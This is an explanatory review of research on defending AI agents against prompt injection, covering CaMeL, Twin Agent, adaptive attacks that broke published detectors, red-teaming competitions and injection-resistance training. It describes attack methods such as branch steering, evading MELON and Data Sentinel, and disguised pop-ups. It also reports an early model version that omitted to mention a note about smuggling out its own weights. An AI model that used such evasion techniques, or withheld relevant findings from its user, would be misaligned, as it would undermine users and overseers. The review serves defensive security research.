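Agents that operate a screen seem even less suited to planning in advance, because they normally choose each action from a screenshot taken after the previous one. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write a program with branches for the situations that might arise. At each stage, the reader describes the screen. A separate model call then checks a prediction, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and returns yes or no. The interpreter uses that result to choose a branch before the agent clicks or types.

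These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that did not run. Shared standard routines handled common events, such as closing cookie notices, so the planner could focus on the particular task.

The researchers report that the secured agent kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks. Of the 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the secured agent solved 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) with a single attempt. The higher figure is useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked. The comparison was also lenient, because a 15-step limit had reduced the unprotected agent's score from a published 58.1% to 37.7%.

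CaMeL used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. Foerster and colleagues also tried Fides, a Microsoft design based on information-flow control, which calls the planner after every step but hides tool outputs from it. Fides completed a similar share of tasks but increased token use by a factor of 29.6, because each call sent the planner the full history.

Hidden text could no longer add steps, but an attacker could still influence which branch the agent took. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In one attack, they drew a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already included a step to find and dismiss cookie notices, so the reader returned the position of the fake one and the agent clicked it, opening a site the attacker controlled. In the other, small changes to an advertisement's pixels made the reader return a plausible but false position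 for the item it was looking for.

CaMeL's policies offer little protection here because a policy can check the recipient of an email, but "click at these coordinates" has no meaning without the screen, which only the reader sees. The researchers therefore tried comparing the screenshot with the page's structure, and asking a second model to check the reader's answer. The comparison stopped the fake notice in one kind of advertisement but not in another. The second model could not separate fake notices from real ones without disrupting ordinary tasks. The pixel attack got past both checks, even at settings that caused many false alarms.

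These attacks relied on the attacker knowing the user's task and being able to roughly predict the program. That is realistic for cookie notices, which appear on many sites. Diverting a bank transfer would be much harder, because the program would need to contain a suitable branch and the attacker might have to fool the reader several times in a row. Branch steering therefore gives attackers far fewer options than ordinary injection, though a single wrong click can still cause harm.

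### What the machine-checked definitions prove

Tests like these can find successful attacks but cannot show that none exist. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead proves theorems about simplified agents, with every step checked by the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. These agents have a fixed plan and a monitor, which is software that allows or refuses each tool call.

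The first difficulty is defining security. The traditional definition, noninterference, requires that nothing the attacker observes depend on the user's secrets. This is too strict, because an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times would violate it in normal use. Calling an agent insecure whenever it obeys an injected instruction would also be too strict. If hidden text makes the assistant send those free times, the attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

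Dongol therefore compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both have the same plan and monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. Let *s* and *s′* be two possible values of the user's secrets. An agent leaks the pair (*s*, *s′*) if the attacker can send it the same text in both cases and observe different results. The real agent is relatively secure if

every pair (*s*, *s′*) that it leaks is also a pair that the reference agent leaks.

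The attacker may need to send the reference agent different text to make it leak the same pair. Sending the free times therefore passes, because a genuine request would make the reference agent send them too, but sending a password reset code fails because no email would make the reference agent send one.

The main theorem concerns a "fence", a monitor that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. If the fence permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. If the agent reads the content before losing its tools, an injection can use them in between. The theorem assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing, that each injection makes a single call, and that the secrets do not affect when the model follows an injection.

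A fence resembles the change of abilities that Meta allows during a session. Its obvious drawback is that Maria's assistant could not send a reply once it had read a client's email. The definition doesn't account for this loss, and even an agent that refuses every call is relatively secure, so usefulness needs a separate test.

Dongol gives verdicts on 25 example agents, some of which bear directly on CaMeL. A dual-LLM agent without labels can leak private notes, because hidden text can make the reader model copy them into an answer that the program then sends to the attacker. With labels like CaMeL's, the agent is secure however the reader model behaves, provided the attacker cannot see refused calls. But the monitor in this example also refuses the legitimate reply.

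Another example shows a weakness in labels that follow only the data. The program queries the reader and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both digits are public, so each passes the label check, but hidden text can make the choice between them depend on the user's private notes. CaMeL has a stricter mode that also labels a value with the conditions that led to it. It should close this leak, but Dongol has not yet modelled it.

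Relative security can also allow a serious leak. Suppose the normal task lets an outsider guess a secret code and tells them whether the guess is right. Even with the reference agent, the outsider can then tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them, so under the definition an injection that sends out the whole code adds no new leak. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, that rules this case out, and the fence theorem holds under it.

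The theorems cover only leaks, so they would not apply to an injection that opened a window. They also exclude systems with several agents, poisoned tool descriptions, and agents that choose each step as they go, like Codex in Bolin's account. Even for an agent with a fixed plan, the theorems apply only if the product meets their assumptions. One is that displaying a reply has no effect the attacker can see, but EchoLeak worked by displaying an image. Another is that attackers cannot write to trusted sources, so a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations cannot be treated as trusted.

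### Twin Agent

CaMeL's planner is hard to attack because it never sees outside data, but for the same reason it often cannot finish its task. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the separation slightly. An Explore Agent reads untrusted text but cannot take privileged actions, and a Safe Agent takes those actions without seeing the text. Before each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a short hint. In most of the tests, a hint could be at most 100 characters long, and a detector blocked hints that looked like injections.

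Twin Agent relies on the observation that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long passages of text, whereas a useful hint can be very short, such as one that only identifies the function containing a bug. But the hint still comes from an untrusted source and reaches a model with tools, so the design cannot guarantee control-flow integrity.

Hu and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks. In SWE-bench, agents fix real software bugs. The researchers added instructions to the bug reports telling the agent to delete a file or write a secret code to a new file. The other two benchmarks were AgentDojo and a set of 60 tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent, which involve customer records and finance. The attack success rates below are per attacked task.

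| Benchmark and model | Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with attacks, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |

The AgentDojo comparison slightly exaggerates CaMeL's disadvantage. To save computing time, the researchers let CaMeL's planner try three times instead of ten, and CaMeL's original paper reported that it completed about 35% of tasks. Twin Agent also had a large drop on the Slack tasks, from 90.5% to 66.7%, that its average doesn't show. Still, Twin Agent completed about twice as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL did.

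Hu and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, because the attacks in the table were not designed for Twin Agent. They used another language model to write hints that might persuade the Safe Agent, then put text in the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy those hints. In a separate test, the Explore Agent copied them every time. Over complete tasks, malicious hints passed the detector at least once in 57 of 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of the 232 (4.7%).

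When the researchers ran those 11 tasks five more times each, no attack succeeded, and they concluded that the earlier successes were random. The reruns offer little reassurance. If an attack had an independent 4.7% chance of succeeding in each run, all 55 attacks would still fail about 7% of the time. An attacker who can file many bug reports also gets many chances to succeed. The researchers did not test an attack that adjusts its hints during a task, because it would have cost too much.

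Allowing longer hints helped the agent complete more tasks but also made attacks more successful, so developers can choose a limit that balances the two. With limits of 50 or 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent. Twin Agent suits bug repair better than CaMeL because a programmer, human or AI, often has to see one test fail before deciding what to try next. CaMeL's fixed program is safer for a bank transfer, where the steps are predictable and a single mistake is expensive.

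The SWE-bench tests also counted an attack as successful only if the agent deleted a file or wrote a secret code, both conspicuous actions. A hint recommending a careless repair could fit into 100 characters and look like ordinary advice. The Safe Agent might then introduce a security flaw while appearing to do its job, and the tests would not have counted it.

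## October 2025: published defences meet attackers who adapt

Hu and colleagues attacked their own design, Twin Agent, before publishing it. Most designers of earlier defences had only tried a fixed list of attacks, often the one supplied with a benchmark, and reported that hardly any succeeded. In October 2025, 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tailored an attack to each of 12 published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90% against most of them.

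### What a fixed list leaves out

AgentDojo's standard attack is a single message template with a blank for the attacker's goal. The wording is public and does not change, so a detector can score well just by recognising it. That score is a poor predictor of whether the detector would catch the same request worded differently.

Suppose *p*(*x*) is the chance that text *x* makes a defended agent do what the attacker wants. A fixed test estimates the average of *p*(*x*) over the texts on its list. But attackers choose what they send, so the victim's risk depends on the highest *p*(*x*) among the texts an attacker could find. The average can be near zero while the maximum is near one. CAISI's tests had already shown such a gap, between 11% and 81%.

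Researchers had learned the same lesson with image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier give the wrong answer, and many published defences worked only until somebody attacked them specifically. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which researchers broke 13 such defences, although the designers had already tested them against adaptive attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) cites work from earlier in 2025 in which Qiusi Zhan, the lead author of InjecAgent, and colleagues got past each of eight prompt injection defences more than half the time.

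### Four ways to look for an attack

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Run them against the defended system and score the results.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Use them to update the method of proposing new ones, then repeat.

The loop takes four forms, depending on how the attacker produces the candidates:

- *Gradients.* The attacker uses the model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to change, as in the optimised attack on StruQ. Nasr and colleagues found such methods unreliable and used one on only a single defence.
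- *Reinforcement learning.* An attacker model writes a text, receives the system's response and a score, and revises the text over five rounds. It does this in 32 separate sessions for each example. Training then makes the model more likely to write texts like those that scored well.
- *Search.* A language model rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, after reading how the target responded to them. A second model rates from 1 to 10 how close each attempt came, so that the search can build on near misses. It stops after 800 tries.
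- *People.* More than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, then edit their text and try again.

### Ten defences, before and after

Two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, deal only with jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers out of a model. The other ten target prompt injection, and the researchers ran eight of those on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The success rates below are shares of cases, and the search succeeded on a case if any of up to 800 tries worked.

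| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median tries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
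| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last. Meta SecAlign is itself a model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time. When the researchers combined spotlighting with this model, the fixed attack succeeded in 1% of cases and the search in 99%.

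Spotlighting and sandwiching gave Gemini almost no protection, since the search needed about as many tries as it did against the undefended agent. The search needed more tries against the detectors, but 46 is still not many for an automated attacker. Two of the detectors also nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed.

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even when the agent had no defence. Testing only that attack on that model could have made any defence look perfect. The search succeeded in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with spotlighting, so some defences helped a model that was already harder to attack.

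The researchers used reinforcement learning to attack the remaining two defences, StruQ and Data Sentinel. StruQ's original test measured whether an attacker could make the model print a chosen phrase, and the new attack did so in every case. Most of the successful texts imitated system instructions in ordinary words, which StruQ's front end can't filter out the way it deletes forged boundary tokens.

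### Defences that rely on a secret

Data Sentinel and MELON both apply a hidden test that the attacker supposedly does not know about.

Data Sentinel screens a document before the application's main model reads it. A separate detector model is told to repeat a secret key and ignore the document that follows. If the detector repeats the key, the software treats the document as safe. If it doesn't, the document presumably contains an instruction that the detector followed instead. The designers trained the detector to be especially susceptible to such instructions.

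An attacker therefore needs a text that gets past the detector but still changes what the main model does. Nasr and colleagues tested this with two simple tasks, judging whether a message was positive or negative and judging whether it was spam, where the user asked for one and the attacker wanted the other. The attacker model found texts that presented the attacker's task as a reasonable reading of the user's and did not stop the detector from repeating the key. The main model then performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

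Security engineers usually assume that attackers know how a system works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. Only something easy to replace, such as a key, should need to stay secret. Data Sentinel has such a key, but the attacker's text did not need to contain it.

MELON runs the agent twice. The first run is normal, and MELON records every tool call. In the second, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. Writing a summary shouldn't involve sending an email or making a payment, so if the second run repeats a tool call from the first, MELON treats the call as coming from an instruction in the tool results and raises an alarm.

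This works only if hostile text has the same effect in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases with no information about MELON, because some of the texts it found happened to work only in the real run. With full knowledge of MELON's design, the search quickly found a general solution, which was to make the hostile instruction apply only when the task was not a summary. This raised the success rate to 95%.

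Nassi and colleagues propose running each request twice, once with the outside data and once without it for comparison. This should resist the trick, because the attacker cannot influence a comparison run that never includes the hostile text.

### People and automated search

In 29 scenarios, the search and the competitors attacked the same defence on the same model. In every scenario at least one competitor succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the competitors, because the search had one run per scenario and up to several hundred competitors each had their own chance. Only three competitors tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two, so it was roughly as good as a committed individual.

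The competition's per-submission results are harder to interpret. With MELON, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro (with reasoning on) fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A detector is very unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, so the rise probably comes from differences in who attempted each challenge and what they had already learned.

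Automated attackers have since improved. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced a model trained through self-play to find weaknesses in other models, partly because OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers the model too effective to release.

### How far the result reaches

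Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large budgets and a lot of feedback, including each detector's confidence score when they searched for attacks against detectors. Somebody emailing Maria has nothing like that budget or feedback. They can't see her assistant's reasoning or its failures, and they find out that an attack worked only if something reaches them.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because an attacker can often subscribe to the same assistant and practise on their own mailbox. Cato's researchers did much the same with Copilot. The search usually took fewer than 50 tries, which would cost little and might not attract the provider's attention.

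A more serious problem is that the table's two success rates measure different things. The fixed attack uses a set text, while the search counts as a success if any one of up to 800 tries works. A text that worked once may fail when it reaches Maria, so a rate of 99% does not mean that 99% of hostile emails would succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised a similar mismatch in tests of jailbreaks. Still, luck alone is unlikely to explain the whole increase, especially for PIGuard, where the fixed attack never worked.

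In June 2026, Ma and colleagues tested a weaker and more realistic attacker. It is not told which defence it faces, only how often its text succeeds. It has six rounds to improve the text, which has to work across different user requests. On GPT-4o mini, this attacker raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, and against Protect AI's detector from 7.2% to 15.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%. These defences are therefore weaker than fixed tests suggest, but an attacker with limited feedback succeeds much less often than the ones Nasr and colleagues built.

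Success also depended on how much the user left open. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests into three groups:

- The user specifies the action and all its details, such as a new postal address.
- The user specifies the action, but the agent must look up a detail, such as the amount of a bill.
- The user leaves the action itself to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

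With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases in the first group and 54.2% in the last. When a user asks the agent to do whatever a document requires, hostile text can pass as another of the document's instructions, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions has little to detect. Maria makes this kind of request when she tells her assistant to deal with a client's email.

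The 2025 study is also limited because it mostly tested defences one at a time. It combined the outer defences with Meta SecAlign, and the search still succeeded in 64% of cases against that model with PIGuard. But it did not test attacks on a complete product with several filters, user confirmations and restrictions on outgoing traffic. There is little evidence on whether layering defences helps. Munirathinam, who develops a detection tool, found that an adaptive attacker could reduce the number of attacks one of the tool's detectors caught from 19 of 20 to none. In another test, the full set of detectors caught all 20 texts, but the attacker had adapted those texts to only one detector.

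Nasr and colleagues also left out designs that fix the agent's plan in advance, such as CaMeL, because their attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Five of the 14 authors had worked on CaMeL, but the reason is sound, because an attacker cannot add a step to a finished program by refining the hostile text.

Ma and colleagues did include such designs. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other on four of the five models. Two less restrictive designs, Progent and ROPE, lowered the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points. Progent limits the agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request, and ROPE accepts a sensitive input, such as a payment recipient, only if its value can be traced to the user. Adapted attacks on either design succeeded in no more than 11% of cases in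 any group of requests.

### What detectors are good for

Detectors are still of some use because developers can add one without changing the agent's model, and it will stop many crude or widely copied attacks. Nasr and colleagues call detectors a useful but limited part of a larger defence. As with EchoLeak, the texts that got past detectors often resembled routine office mail, such as a policy requiring staff to log a change.

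Detectors also interfere with legitimate work. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector reduced completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, even when there was no attack. If Maria's assistant stopped work that often, she would probably switch the detector off.

Some designers now test their defences more rigorously. *AttriGuard* (2026), for instance, presents a defence and tests it with an attack that evolves texts over many rounds, using a description of the defence and a record of which tool calls it blocked. Such tests can reveal weaknesses but, as Nasr and colleagues point out, cannot prove that none remain.

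### Two public competitions

Competitions also avoid a fixed list of attacks, because hundreds of people keep inventing new ones. The security company Gray Swan has run two large competitions with support from AI developers and Britain's AI Security Institute.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first competition, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built with 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded across 44 scenarios, and every model failed at least once in every scenario. In some scenarios the attacker was the user, for example someone trying to get another patient's medical records from an assistant. In others the attacker planted text in outside data.

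Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% and 4.2%. These rates are per user session, so they are much higher than the 3.4% success rate across all attempts. The comparison between indirect and direct attacks is rough because participants chose where to focus their effort, but it suggests that the models of early 2025 resisted malicious users better than malicious instructions in data.

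The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. One try caused a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, most models failed in nearly every scenario.

The second competition, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, covered only indirect injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not comparable with the first competition's because the scenarios, models and units differed.

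The second competition also defined success more strictly. In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and then hide it from the user. Ordinary code checked the tool calls, and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion, such as whether it gave any sign of the attack. The attack had to score above 7 on every criterion.

This condition makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. About 16% of attempts made Gemini 2.5 Pro take the harmful action, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the published 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, about 24% of the attempts that led to the harmful action passed the check, so its published rate implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Maria might notice the attacks that failed only on concealment, though perhaps not before they did damage.

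Other choices also affected the rates. The organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect some of these models, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that used ordinary software tools, 3.1% against agents that operated a screen and 2.5% against coding agents. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

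Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models to see how well they transferred. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who can beat the most resistant model can therefore reuse the attack widely, and developers will overestimate a strong model's security if they test it with attacks collected from weak ones.

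The same caution applies to newer models. The collected attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been part of the competition. Nobody had adapted the attacks to Gemini 3 Pro, so the lower rate may overstate the progress.

A large collection of attacks can also lack variety. One participant wrote 63 of the selected attacks from a single template, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported in November 2026 that training on more collected attacks had left agents easier to hijack, and that a bigger collection may just contain more copies of the same attack. Gray Swan has continued to collect attacks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026)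 reported in October 2026 that the new version of the contest focuses on agents and offers $300,000 in prizes.

### Ordinary-looking pop-ups

A page's appearance can also mislead agents that browse the web. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences against pop-ups that contained no obviously hostile instruction. A user might ask an agent to find the cheapest hotel in New York. On the booking site, a pop-up shows a message that the session has expired and a button for signing in. The button leads to the attacker's page, but its address appears only in the page's code. The attack succeeds if the agent requests a file, types something into a fake login form or grants a permission.

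The researchers tested one agent that saw only screenshots and another that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. An automated attacker had information on how each defence worked and up to ten tries to adjust the pop-up's wording and the page background. On average, the adapted attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs against both agents.

That average exaggerates the effect of adapting, because the original pop-ups already succeeded in 92.0% of runs against the undefended screenshot agent and 89.3% against the other. Both agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, so the figures may not apply to the best commercial agents. The adapted pages also worked on two other open models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%.

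The effect of adapting is clearer for defences that initially worked. SnapGuard, which examines screenshots to detect attacks, initially limited the attack success rate against the second agent to 15.9%, mainly because plain borders made the pages look suspiciously simple. Adapted pages raised the rate to 80.6%. In-Context Defense, which shows the agent examples of cautious behaviour, initially limited the rate against the screenshot agent to 36.9%, and adaptation raised it to 69.8%.

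Attackers could defeat a detector by changing the style of an attack, even without adapting it to that detector. Two versions of a detector called WARD stopped every attack on the second agent when the pop-ups came from an older set that stated the harmful task openly. They barely reduced the success rate of the disguised pop-ups.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained the larger version of WARD on their own attack pages, which cut the success rate to zero on both agents. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups built from the same pages, depending on the agent. The zero success rate was also measured on the original pop-ups, not on new ones adapted to the retrained detector, so it doesn't show that the detector would stop attackers who adapt again.

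## From November 2025: models trained to ignore injected instructions

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues broke Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, in 96% of test cases. The large developers kept training their models anyway, and there is a good argument for doing so. Maria does not need the guarantee that Bhattarai and Vu's theorem rules out, because if only one hostile email in a million worked, injection would be among the smaller risks of using email.

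People also take in instructions and data through the same channel. If a supplier's invoice asks for the company's passwords, an office worker does not send them, because she knows what invoices are for and what her employer wants. Unlike CaMeL with its fixed plans, a model with the same understanding could read a client's email, carry out the requests that Maria would approve of and ignore the rest, without asking her to confirm every step.

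Google DeepMind (2025) had already trained Gemini 2.5 on injection attacks, aiming only to make them harder and more expensive, and warned that no model was completely immune. But from November 2025, developers began to publish much lower attack success rates, including some against attackers who adapt.

### How the training works

Anthropic described its method when it released Claude Opus 4.5 that month. The method uses reinforcement learning on tasks that include simulated web pages with injected instructions, some of which look official or urgent. The model earns a reward for recognising these instructions and refusing to follow them.

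The reward must not favour an agent that just refuses everything. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe a reward that also counts the user's task:

reward = *u* × (1 − *a*)

Here *u* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and *a* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. The agent gets no reward if it obeys the attacker or gives up.

The training also needs new attacks, because the model soon stops learning from a fixed list. Developers therefore train a second model, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, to write them. OpenAI says that training GPT-Red used as much computing power as some of the company's largest runs of this kind. It trained GPT-Red at the same time as a varied group of defending models, so each side faced increasingly strong opponents (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI then used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6. The company acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less practice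 with images and with attacks spread over several turns.

Smaller developers use similar training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, which released its first open-weight model that year, describes safety training on tasks with injected instructions and dangerous tool calls, some supplied by Gray Swan. A judging model receives a description of the unsafe action to look for. Reflection dropped tasks that the model being trained already handled reliably.

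Developers then add filters around the trained model. Anthropic's classifiers scan untrusted content for hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons as it enters the context. Some of the company's products also offer an "auto mode", which adds a second classifier to block dangerous tool calls.

Training a model to ignore text can have side effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, the test report published with the model, describes two cases in which early versions left out things the user should have heard. In one simulation, the model found a note from an earlier copy of itself about how to smuggle out its own weights and did not mention it. Anthropic attributes both omissions to its work against injection. Maria would want her assistant to ignore the instructions in a hostile email but still tell her about the email.

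### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published more detailed injection results than most developers. The table lists its Opus models in order of release. The results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and the screen-control result for Opus 4.5, come from tests with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Model | Surface | Attempts per scenario | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
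|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | 100 | 8.0% of attacks the agent encountered | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | Screen control | 200 | 0% of scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen control | 1 | 17.8% | |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen control | 200 | 78.6% of scenarios | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 10 | 31.5% of attempts, 81 of 129 scenarios | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | Screen control | 200 | 7.14% of attempts, 7 of 14 scenarios | 5.11%, 8 of 14 |
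| Opus 5 | Browser | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | Screen control | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |

Changes in the tests probably explain much of the models' apparent decline and recovery in the table. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had a perfect score on screen control, so Anthropic committed to developing stronger attacks. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 may reflect those stronger attacks as much as a weaker model. The screen-control test also has only 14 scenarios, so 78.6% is 11 of 14, and a single scenario changes the score by about seven percentage points.

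The browser test changed too. For Opus 4.5, an automated attacker had 100 attempts per environment, and Anthropic counted only attacks that the agent came across. A language model judged the results and sometimes recorded successes that had not happened. By the time of Opus 5, professional red-teamers (people hired to test a system by attacking it) supplied the attacks, Anthropic had chosen environments in which the agent always saw them, and ordinary code checked the outcome. The 1.4% for Opus 4.5 and the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 were measured differently in nearly every respect, including whether safeguards were on.

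Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be compared much more directly, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports results for both models on the same tests. Browser attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. In coding environments, with 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, the success rate fell from 7.03% to 0.56%, although the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 23 to 13. These results are the best evidence that training can greatly reduce the rate of successful attacks from one model to the next.

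That progress does not automatically extend to every model or surface. Claude Mythos 5, which is much better than Opus 5 at exploiting software flaws, resisted almost all the coding attacks, but 29.7% of the browser attempts succeeded against it, compared with 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5. Extended thinking made Opus 4.8 do worse in the browser test but better in the coding test. A buyer can therefore infer little from a model's coding results about how it will perform in a browser.

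No browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. Attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios without the safeguards, so the result can't be credited to the model alone. Even if attackers could break 2.3% of all similar scenarios, a sample of 129 would contain no successes about one time in 20. Anthropic describes attackers who refine their attacks against the model, but does not report that they designed them to get past auto mode. It also does not report with these results how often auto mode blocks legitimate work, which was the main drawback of the detectors that Ma and colleagues tested.

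### What repeated attempts show

Before Opus 5, Anthropic also reported results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its first competition. For Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the formula given earlier would predict:

- after 10 attempts, 1 − 0.953^10 = 38%
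- after 100 attempts, 1 − 0.953^100 = 99%

The prediction is close for ten attempts but badly wrong for 100. As in CAISI's tests, the chance of success must vary widely between scenarios, so the later attempts are mostly made on the hard ones.

A simple model reproduces the reported figures almost exactly. Suppose that 37% of scenarios withstand every attack in the collection, and that each attempt on the other 63% has an independent 7.5% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt is 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. The model predicts that at least one attack will succeed in 34% of scenarios after ten attempts and in 63% after 100. Other mixtures would also fit, so this does not prove that the scenarios fall into two groups, but it shows how much their vulnerability must vary to produce these results.

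The gap is partly good news for defenders. The attacker failed in more than a third of cases, whereas extrapolating from a single-attempt success rate would have suggested that a persistent attacker almost always succeeds. However, the average understates the risk for scenarios that can be broken. In the simple model, an attacker targeting one of these succeeds within ten attempts 54% of the time. The remaining 37% of scenarios withstood every attack in the collection, but a new attack might break some of them.

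Without safeguards, successful browser attacks on Opus 5 were even more concentrated in a few scenarios. Attackers broke 8.5% of scenarios within ten tries, and more than four in ten attempts in those scenarios succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 3.70% chance of success, attackers would have broken about 31% of scenarios. Anthropic could learn more from studying the 11 broken scenarios than from the average success rate.

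Attempts do sometimes behave as if they were independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes tests on a very small open model (1.5 billion parameters) that followed an injected instruction nearly half the time. Ten varied attempts almost always produced at least one success, and resending a single text ten times lowered the estimated chance of success only to 93.6%. A model that follows injected instructions this often has few hard cases to slow an attacker down.

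### "Never fully solved" and "may have been solved"

On 22 December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, a post about its browser agent, that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A July 2026 headline suggested that it might have been solved. GPT-Red and Opus 5 both appeared that month, and both had results good enough to explain the optimism.

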